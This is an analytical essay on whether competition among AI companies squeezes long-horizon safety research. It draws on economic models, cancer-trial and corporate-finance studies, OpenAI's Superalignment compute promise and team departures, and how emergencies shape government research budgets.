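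Competition plausibly makes companies more short-sighted. A company that expects to fall behind may doubt that it will still be training leading models when slow-payoff research produces results.

The third problem is measurement. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers would respond strongly to incentive pay. Most jobs involve several tasks, and time spent on one leaves less time and energy for the others, so rewarding one task can take effort away from the rest.

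A hypothetical safety researcher works 40 hours a week. Her employer wants her to spend 25 hours looking for flaws in the next AI model and 15 hours on theory for future ones. It can count the flaws she finds, but it won't know for years whether the theory is any good. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and divides her time as her employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for each flaw, every hour she moves from theory to flaw-hunting earns her more money for the same work. In the simplest version of this economic model, where only her total hours tire her, even a small bonus leads her to drop the theory entirely. An employer that cares enough about the theory does better by paying no bonus.

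Many real researchers care about the theory, and some took the job because of it, so a small bonus would probably shift only a few of the 15 hours.

An employer could also split the job in two and pay the theorist a fixed salary. OpenAI did something like this when it gave slow-payoff alignment work to a separate Superalignment team. But an executive still has to divide compute between teams, and only some of the executive's own tasks are easy to measure. Investors and directors can see revenue, users and benchmark scores every quarter, but not whether a theory of alignment is half right. Competition makes the visible results matter more to the executive's career, which works much like a bigger bonus for flaws. The slow-payoff team could then lose compute even if nobody at the company thought its work had become less valuable.

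### Cancer trials and the cost of waiting

These arguments are plausible, but a model can make almost anything look plausible, so it helps to check them against industries with longer records. Cancer research provides the best test of the argument about delay. A company that wants approval for a cancer drug must usually show that the drug extends patients' lives, so trials take much longer when most patients survive for a decade than when most die within a year or two. Researchers can therefore use survival times to estimate how long a project would take, even if no company ever started it.

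Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show the difference. A private company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

Budish and colleagues matched patients' survival rates to a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Companies and public bodies ran nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10% of whom survived for five years. They ran just over 6,000 trials for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long, and only about 500 trials to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, each 10-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

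Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers get fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which US regulators accept blood counts and bone-marrow tests as evidence that a drug works. These surrogate endpoints are early signs that stand in for the outcome that matters, so trials can be shorter even when patients live for a long time. Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and their number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers were just easier to study.

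A sensible funder would also prefer quicker results, other things being equal, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that companies are too impatient. The comparison with public funding is stronger evidence. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with about 13% fewer privately financed trials and 8.6% fewer publicly financed ones. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. About half the trials in the registry had no recorded sponsor, which is a weakness, but this would bias the comparison only if the missing records were related to survival.

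The consequences may be large. Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life to delays in bringing treatments to market. They value those years at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate covers everything patients would have gained from shorter trials, so it does not measure the effect of corporate short-sightedness alone.

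Another study of cancer trials, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, disputes the pattern. It found that drug companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Five-year survival for stage III breast, prostate and colorectal cancer is between about 72% and 99%, far above the rates for stomach and liver cancer at a similar stage. This is weak evidence against Budish and colleagues, because breast and prostate cancer are very common and the number of potential customers could explain the companies' interest. Budish's team also found the pattern between stages of the same cancer, which the number of customers explains less well.

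The basic finding about delay probably applies to AI safety, because managers in both fields have to wait years for results that someone else may end up using. The size of the effect does not carry over, because the study can't separate short-sightedness from the effect of patents. Drug companies usually have 20 years of patent protection from the date they file, so a long trial uses up years in which they could have sold the drug without competitors. Patents probably matter little for alignment research, much of which companies publish freely.

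The finding about surrogate endpoints may be the most useful, because managers would probably fund more slow-payoff safety research if they had an early sign of success that they trusted. The Superalignment experiments, in which a weak AI model stood in for human supervisors, were an attempt to create something similar. But doctors and regulators broadly agree that blood measures predict survival in leukaemia, while alignment researchers have no comparable agreement about tests on current models. If a poor surrogate became the target, researchers would work towards it and neglect whatever it missed, just as the researcher with the bonus neglects theory. Ren and colleagues found that some safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, which suggests how easily this could happen.

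### Earnings targets and stock-market listings

Evidence about pressure from investors comes from a late-2003 survey of 401 financial executives, reported in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005). The survey asked what their companies might do if they were about to miss an earnings target. About 80% said their company would cut discretionary spending, such as research and development, advertising or maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value.

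*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) describes a hypothetical project that survey respondents had to judge. The project would earn a 16% return at a company whose capital cost 12%, so it was clearly worth doing, but it would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, respondents put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still exactly match analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make it miss them by 10 cents.

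One executive said in an interview that his company had four valuable long-term projects and enough money for all of them, but went ahead with only two because the finance chief worried about missing the next few quarters' targets.

Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part in the survey, and they described what they thought their companies would do. The 80% figure also combines research with advertising and maintenance, so some executives may have been thinking only of advertising. Studies of actual behaviour offer some support for the survey's findings. A literature summary in *A double-edged sword* lists short-term earnings pressure among the reasons companies cut research spending.

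Of the technology companies, 90% were willing to cut discretionary spending, compared with 79% of other companies. This makes the finding more relevant to AI developers, although only about 40 technology companies took part. Private companies were about as willing (86%) as public ones (80%), and the gap could easily be due to chance. So the stock market can't be the only source of the pressure. Lenders, private investors and executives' own reputations may also matter, and staying private would not necessarily protect a frontier developer's slow-payoff research.

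Listing on a stock market might still change what a company researches, but a before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. If companies tend to list just after a breakthrough, their research will probably look worse afterwards even if listing has no effect. The economist Shai Bernstein makes this point in *IPOs and Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), he therefore compared companies that listed with companies that applied to list and then withdrew.

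Companies that withdraw their applications to list may also have different research prospects from those that go public, so the study used movements in the NASDAQ index during the two months after each company applied. A falling market leads more companies to withdraw, for reasons that probably have little to do with their research, which comes close to assigning some listings by chance. The data covered thousands of technology companies that listed or withdrew between 1985 and 2003 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

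The quality of companies' own innovations, measured from their patents, fell by 40% over the five years after they went public, according to Third Way's *Innovator's Dilemma*. Bernstein found that skilled inventors left and those who stayed became less productive. Third Way explains that early employees often sold their shares and joined new companies. But the companies also hired new inventors and acquired innovations from outside, so their total innovation may have fallen by much less than 40%.

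These departures are a plausible risk for any AI developer that sells shares to the public, including Anthropic, which filed to do so in 2026. A safety researcher with valuable shares can afford to leave. If she continues the same work at a nonprofit, the field may lose little apart from her access to unreleased models, but the company may have to abandon a five-year project that only she understood. A listed company could replace lost product research by buying a start-up, but it would find few for sale that do long-term alignment research.

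The 40% figure is weak evidence about safety spending. Patents are a poor measure of alignment research, and Budish and colleagues point out that Bernstein had no direct measure of how long projects took to reach the market. His finding of lower-quality innovation therefore doesn't show that companies switched to quicker projects. Most of the companies in his sample were also very different from a developer that spends billions of dollars on compute in a few months.

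These studies show that companies respond to delay and to investors, two of the routes by which competition might act. But none of them compares companies with many rivals to companies with few, so the claim that rivalry itself reduces slow-payoff research still depends mostly on the models.

### When competition could help

The two-firm example assumes that customers don't care which firm does safety research. If a firm that moved 10% of its budget won back more than 3.8 of the 5 points it lost, moving would be the better choice whatever its rival did. Some safety work may well win back that much. For example, a bank choosing between two AI models can ask about security and check how often each model leaks confidential data.

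A customer can't easily check whether a developer is making progress on supervising systems that don't exist yet, and might not pay extra even if it could. Recruits are a more promising source of pressure to fund this work. Researchers who want to work on long-term alignment can ask how much compute they would get, and their friends inside the company can tell them whether to believe the answer. This is the kind of "race to the top" that Amodei describes. It gives companies a reason to fund visible slow-payoff teams while good researchers are scarce, though a prominent announcement might attract researchers almost as well as steady funding, at least for a while.

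A company with a big lead has more freedom. In the race model, the leader's safety rises with its lead when everyone knows their relative positions. A leader also has more to lose from a disaster. In the two-firm example, reducing the risk by 2.4 percentage points is worth 1.2 points to a firm expecting a prize of 50, but nearly 2.2 points to one expecting 90. If a comfortable lead also meant that moving cost that firm 2 points instead of 5, it would fund the research on its own.

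Leads in AI are short. A company that is three months ahead can use those months to test its next model, but not to complete research that takes five years. It would have to start that research long before knowing whether it would be ahead when the results arrived. Slow-payoff research therefore depends on whether managers expect to have a lead for years.

Competition can also increase research in general. When a monopolist develops a better product, the new profits partly replace those it already earns. Two evenly matched firms earn less until one pulls ahead, which gives both a strong reason to invest in something new. If competition is too fierce, the reward for pulling ahead may shrink so much that firms stop trying. Moderate competition could therefore produce more innovation than either extreme.

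This argument applies to safety research only where it also helps a company compete. Work on human feedback often does, because it makes a model more useful. Some interpretability research might, if it helps engineers find out why a model makes mistakes. Research on containing a model whose aims its developer doesn't trust is much less useful to a product team, so a firm trying to get ahead of its rivals would have little reason to fund it.

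Finally, the race has attracted enormous investment to AI, and some of that money pays for safety. If a company raised its safety budget from 100 to 200 units while the slow-payoff share fell from 40% to 25%, slow-payoff research would receive 50 units instead of 40.

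## What happened to long-horizon safety work at AI companies as they competed?

OpenAI is the best-documented case. In 2023 it promised to devote a fifth of its existing compute to research on controlling AI smarter than humans. The team leading that research got far less, according to people who knew the work, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. By early 2026, employees were describing similar shortages on slow projects unrelated to safety. It is much harder to show that competition caused any of this, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed or departing staff and OpenAI's managers had other reasons to act as they did.

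### The promise

The promise appears in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Sutskever wrote with Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to work out how to steer and control AI much smarter than humans. The main alignment methods at the time relied on people judging a model's answers. Leike and Sutskever expected those methods to fail once a model's work was too advanced for people to judge.

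The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To get there, the team would look for ways to train a model on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, partly by using other AI systems to help evaluate them. It would automate the search for bad behaviour in the trained model and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

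Leike and Sutskever said this research would add to OpenAI's existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer. They planned to share the results widely and saw making other companies' models safer as part of their job, so rivals would have benefited for free.

The new team was less of an expansion than it looked. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that, according to Leike, most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined it. The compute commitment was more striking. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and the South China Morning Post reported that the project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

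### What 20% could mean

OpenAI's wording was "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", so the percentage applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

The timetable was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never had a clear measure of its share. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

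Both the 20% and the 5% readings are defensible. Chips last for years, so a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 would have given the researchers a fifth of the total output every year. But if OpenAI meant a fifth of what the chips could do in a single year, it could provide that in four instalments of 5%.

The table applies these readings to an imaginary company that has secured 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its capacity every year. Each percentage is a share of that year's capacity.

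| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all capacity, including new chips | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 1 unit a year, then the rest | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 |

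Anyone who took the promise to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would have expected 300 units over the four years, while the least generous readings give 20. OpenAI would have kept its promise by providing either 20 units a year or 5. If its capacity doubled every year, 20 units would be 2.5% of the total in the fourth year, and 5 units would be about 0.6%. If capacity tripled every year, those shares would be about 0.7% and 0.2%.

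A shrinking share of compute matters even when the amount stays the same. Alignment researchers often want to experiment on the newest models, which take more compute to run and retrain as they get bigger. By the fourth year, the company in the table could be training models with eight times as much compute as in the first, and 20 units would be enough for fewer experiments on them.

### Refused requests and resignations

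Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings, even though its total was far below that amount. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name: "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

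According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. This is presumably a share of OpenAI's total compute. If OpenAI's capacity had stayed at 100 units a year, the team would have received between 0.8 and 1.7 units in the ten months or so before it closed. A schedule of 5 units a year required about 4.2 units by then, and one of 20 units a year required about 16.7. So the team got at most about 40% of what the 5-unit schedule required. OpenAI's capacity was probably growing, in which case the team got somewhat more than this, but older chips do less work per hour, so a count of chip-hours would overstate its share.

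These figures would fit only a schedule that left most of the compute until the fourth year. A company acting in good faith could have given the team 1% in the first year and a great deal in the last, because the research plan needed most of its compute late, once there was an automated researcher to run. But the team kept asking for more compute than it got, so it evidently had uses for it already. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still give a large final instalment to other researchers.

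The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% may not be independent of Kahn's account, since it may have come from some of the same people who talked to him. According to Tech Brew, the magazine's investigation was built on memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. Amodei left well before the promise, so his notes cannot be the source of the figure.

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a couple of days later. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the about 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

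By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of superhuman AI had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, so he was not a neutral observer, and his estimate depends on whom he counted. Still, outsiders can check departures more easily than compute budgets, because people who leave usually say so. The departures may also have done more lasting damage than the refusals of compute, because a project that can get through a year short of chips may not survive losing the few people who understand it.

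Some observers thought the reorganisation could help. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research group. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority. It is plausible that alignment researchers who sit with the people training the next model will find out about its problems sooner, and that their colleagues will be more likely to use their methods. However, this mostly favours work on the next model. A researcher whose manager has a release date will find it harder to spend three years on a problem the release doesn't raise.

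Within weeks, Altman announced a new safety committee that he would lead. It included board members and reviewed OpenAI's safety processes. It could recommend better testing or security, but it was not a team of researchers running experiments on how to supervise superhuman AI. Its job was therefore not really the same as the old team's, although Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it that way.

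### A promise about all safety work

In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. According to the text from Senator Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. They didn't limit the 20% to compute secured by July 2023, and they asked about safety in general.

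Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported the reply from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who told the lawmakers that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. Altman then posted that at least 20% would go to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

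He was partly right, because the original announcement called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that many other teams would contribute. The compute was therefore never for that team alone. The reported 1% to 2% does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since other teams might have used some of the rest of the promised compute on the same problem.

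But the original promise was only about aligning superintelligence. OpenAI listed its work on the safety of current models separately, along with its work on misuse, bias and disinformation, whereas Altman's version of the promise included all of this work.

The difference could be large. Suppose the imaginary company has chosen the schedule of 5 units a year, and that it uses 8 units a year to train its chatbot on human feedback, 4 to test it and 1 to study the alignment of superintelligence. Only the superintelligence research counts toward the original promise, so the company is 4 units short. If all safety work counts, its 13 units are more than twice what it needs, and it could cancel the superintelligence research and still keep its promise. The broader promise might protect the total devoted to safety, but it wouldn't stop near-term work from displacing slow-payoff research.

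OpenAI does not appear to have published a breakdown of the compute it counts towards the 20%. By 2026, it was hard to tell whether the company still recognised the original research as a separate activity. According to Tech Brew, when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing AI from killing or permanently disempowering humanity, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This is a single remark from a press officer, and OpenAI may have had people working on the problem under another name.

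### The code red and the push on ChatGPT

The effects of competition are easier to see in the "code red" that Sam Altman declared at OpenAI in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and its Gemini chatbot had grown to 650 million monthly users by October. OpenAI was still well ahead, reporting 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, but it was losing money and counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Altman told staff that a new reasoning model would be out the following week.

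In his memo, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and asked staff to delay other projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* lists advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse among the delayed projects. Fortune (2025) noted that several of the delayed projects were meant to bring in revenue and help the company break even by 2030.

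A rival's release led OpenAI to put off some of its future income. This is good evidence that competition can move resources inside a company within weeks, and that it can hurt any project whose benefits are more than a few months away, even a profitable one. It is poor evidence about safety research, which was not among the projects that reporters listed. Altman may have protected safety research, it may have had too few people and chips for diverting them to help much, or reporters may not have heard about cuts to it.

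In February 2026, The Irish Times reported, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had often turned down requests for compute in the preceding months from researchers who didn't work on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), or had given them too little to test their ideas. Staff on the image and video models felt neglected, and one person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language. A former senior employee said that anyone outside the main projects felt like "a second-class citizen".

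Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on reasoning models, left after seven years. He had wanted more compute and staff to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew, and the company's leaders turned him down. The dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

According to people who knew about the dispute, Pachocki turned Tworek down because he disagreed with his scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising. A chief scientist's job includes refusing compute to ideas he considers weak, so the refusal alone doesn't show that he was reacting to Google. Similarly, the Superalignment team's experiments would have had to compete with other research on scientific merit even if OpenAI had been the only AI company.

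Chen replied that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 make this plausible, since they put nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending under research and development. But his claim could be true even after a big shift away from foundational research. If its share of compute fell from 80% to 55%, it would still have the majority. Chen was also talking about research in general, so his reply doesn't show how much went to long-horizon safety research.

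One of those who left, Andrea Vallone, worked on near-term safety. She led research on model policy at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told The Irish Times that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Near-term safety work usually also improves the product. This work may have been an exception, because people protected from getting too attached to a chatbot could use it less. If so, competition would threaten some near-term safety work as well.

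### Other closures

OpenAI later closed other teams with safety-related names, but these closures are weaker evidence about research that takes a long time to produce results. In early 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and transferred the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the transfers.

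It is less clear whether the team that closed was a safety team. Ropek wrote that it had worked on making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, but Platformer said its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. Another version of Ropek's article, which the website Ftrain quotes, also describes a team for communicating the mission to the public and to employees. If the team's job was to promote the mission, closing it probably took very little away from alignment research, despite the team's name.

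OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 about the closure and the company's shift towards products, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her testimony was part of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who founded the rival developer xAI.

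Campbell's testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because she gave it under her own name and OpenAI's lawyers could question her. When they did, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than xAI's. As a former employee, she can describe how priorities changed around her, but she can't know for certain why executives changed them. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), though a verdict on Musk's claims does not establish how the company divided its compute.

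By August 2026, OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems had left and its alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

All of these cases come from one company, which depends on investors to cover its losses. Google, Microsoft and Meta have profitable businesses outside AI, so they could more easily keep paying for long-term research during a bad year for their AI products. They may also have more to lose from an embarrassing release. Google declared its own code red after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Goldman recounts that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company's chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out and that people would not have accepted it from Google. Concern for its reputation might therefore lead a large company to fund more near-term safety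 work than a start-up would, but it gives the company little reason to fund research that will only be useful in ten years.

### Was competition the cause?

The Superalignment team's history suggests that rivals' success was not the main reason for cutting long-horizon research. OpenAI started the team in July 2023 and closed it in May 2024, and was ahead of Google throughout. Google's first Gemini model came out in December 2023 and drew ridicule for inaccurate images and text. Google did not catch up convincingly until late 2025.

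Customer demand may have been a bigger problem for OpenAI's safety team than the company's rivals were. Fortune reported that ChatGPT was growing so fast in late 2024 that OpenAI was complaining about a shortage of computing power. A smaller shortage may have occurred a year earlier. Any company with a popular product and too few chips has to refuse someone computing power, but a company without competitors could have made its customers wait. OpenAI had to worry that they would leave, and a leading company can feel that pressure long before a rival catches up.

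Office politics is another possible cause. Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said that the team's problems with compute got worse after that. Altman might have been less willing to give the team compute as a result. The sixth source said that the shortage went back to the beginning, so politics may explain only why it got worse.

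OpenAI's leaders may also have been less interested in long-horizon safety research. When The New Yorker asked why so many safety researchers had left, Altman said that his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Many researchers would agree that testing real models teaches more than theorising about imaginary ones. A leader who believed this would have moved people towards near-term work even without a race.

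The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, remembered the company as taking safety seriously. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he never met people there who laughed in private at those who worried about safety, although he mostly spent time with colleagues who shared the worry. His account is evidence against the idea that the promise was cynical from the start. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that competition squeezed the research, which could happen without anyone being cynical. Aaronson thought it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives.

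Other cases suggest that competition can help safety work. OpenAI created the Superalignment team about seven months after it launched ChatGPT, when much of the industry was rushing to respond. The announcement was partly a job advertisement, with an appeal to leading machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. Competition for talent may therefore have helped create the team, but it did not make OpenAI deliver the compute it had promised.

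Anthropic is probably a more important counterexample. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded it after leaving over concerns about the company's direction, according to The Decoder. It became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors while publishing research on alignment and interpretability. When people like Vallone move there from OpenAI, the field as a whole keeps them. Some staff have moved the other way, including Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026 as its new head of preparedness, TechCrunch reported. But researchers who change companies may have to abandon unfinished projects, and nobody has shown that long-horizon research grew as much at Anthropic as it shrank at OpenAI.

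The public record probably misses other teams that grew, because a manager whose compute budget has doubled is less likely to talk to a reporter than someone who resigns in protest. OpenAI's exit agreements created a bias in the opposite direction. Until May 2024, employees who left and then criticised the company risked losing shares they had already earned, and some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for that reason. Others may have said nothing, so there may have been more refusals than were reported.

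According to the employees who described OpenAI's refusals in 2026, researchers working on video, images and continual learning were also short of compute. This rough comparison suggests that OpenAI was giving less to any work that wouldn't soon improve its main product, rather than singling out safety. That fits the idea that competition hurts research that takes a long time to produce results, whether or not it concerns safety, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without competitors.

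OpenAI could test this with its own records of compute requests since 2023, if they show which team made each request, how soon the team expected useful results, and how much compute it received. If approvals for slow projects fell sharply after strong releases by Google or Anthropic, while approvals for quick projects held steady, competition would be the most likely explanation. If slow safety projects had less success getting compute than equally slow capabilities projects, OpenAI's leaders probably had a more specific objection to safety research.

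## What do emergencies do to research budgets in other fields?

Emergencies in other fields have usually brought researchers more money, mostly for work on the threat that people had just seen. It is less clear whether other research lost funding as a result. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government increased the biodefence budget of its main infectious-disease institute about fortyfold in five years, and the institute's budget for everything else grew too. How much of the increase lasts seems to depend on whether governments turn emergency money into regular budgets before the public loses interest.

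### Why attention fades

Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that the American public rarely focuses on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and remains unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages, which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length.

In the first stage of the cycle, conditions are often at their worst, and some experts may be alarmed, but most people aren't. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and politicians promise that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored, so interest declines. By then, another problem has usually begun to alarm people. In the last stage, the old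 problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

Relying on public alarm for funding is awkward for slow research, because a ten-year programme funded during an emergency will face most of its budget reviews after the public has lost interest.

Downs wrote that the agencies and programmes a government creates when public attention peaks almost always persist after it fades, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more effort on average than one that hasn't. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s for its War on Poverty and which still existed when he wrote. The office's later history only partly supports his claim. Congress replaced it in the mid-1970s and abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office launched, still exists.

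A later test suggests that the time for creating institutions is short. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity in government peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern.

The environment, which Downs used to illustrate the cycle, was a partial exception. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of opinion polls and found that support for environmental protection had lasted, even though people had largely stopped naming pollution when asked about the biggest problems. New programmes probably need public alarm, but established ones may need only this lasting support, because a legislator who would never campaign on a programme may still be reluctant to abolish it.

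### Budgets that stay still and then jump

Government budgets follow a similar pattern. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) describes a theory that Baumgartner had developed with fellow political scientist Bryan Jones. Officials can attend to only a few matters at once. A programme they are not paying attention to gets roughly what it got last year, because a big change is hard to justify without attention. When a problem suddenly seems urgent, its budget may jump, though not necessarily in proportion to the problem.

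To study these jumps, Baumgartner and Epp collected 3,581 annual changes in categories of US federal spending between 1947 and 2009. They ranked the changes from the deepest cut to the largest increase and counted the top and bottom 5%, 180 changes at each end, as "punctuations". Most changes were very small and a few were enormous, while medium-sized changes were much rarer than they would be on a bell curve.

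Disaster relief and insurance had 26 punctuations, or unusually large budget changes, tied with a miscellaneous military category for the most. Fifteen of the 26 were cuts. Social Security had none, because its payments follow a formula and the number of old people changes slowly. New presidents made almost no difference, since about 10% of changes were punctuations both in a president's first budget year and in other years.

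Research budgets were surprisingly stable. Over six decades, general science and basic research had one punctuation (a sudden, large budget change), and health research and training had none. But categories this broad can hide large changes within them. The surge in biodefence research after 2001 transformed one institute but didn't change the overall health research category enough to count as a punctuation.

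Budgets in many Western democracies also combine long stability with occasional large jumps, according to *A general empirical law of public budgets*, which proposed a single formula for the pattern, the power function. Jones himself later co-wrote a paper urging caution about such claims, summarised in PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*. That dispute is about the exact formula and casts little doubt on the jumps.

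Research laboratories cope with sudden changes in funding less well than relief agencies do. An agency that mostly sends out payments can triple its spending one year and cut it the next, but a laboratory can't train specialists in a few months, or quickly get them back if it loses them to a budget cut.

### What voters reward

Elections give politicians one reason to spend after a disaster rather than before it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes from the 3,141 US counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included help for families and payments to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness spending included flood control and earthquake planning.

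Their basic model estimates the vote share of the president's party in each county:

*vote share* = *β₁* × *damage* + *β₂* × *relief* + *β₃* × *preparedness* + *β₄* × *previous vote share* + county effect + year effect

Each *β* measures how strongly that factor is associated with the vote. The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, such as a flood-prone county's consistent preference for Republicans, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country at once. Damage and spending cover the three years before each election and enter the model as logarithms of dollars per person, so an increase from $1 to $10 counts for more than one from $101 to $110.

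Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The government's priorities matched these incentives: between 1985 and 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. When a county suffered more damage, it got more relief spending but not measurably more preparedness spending.

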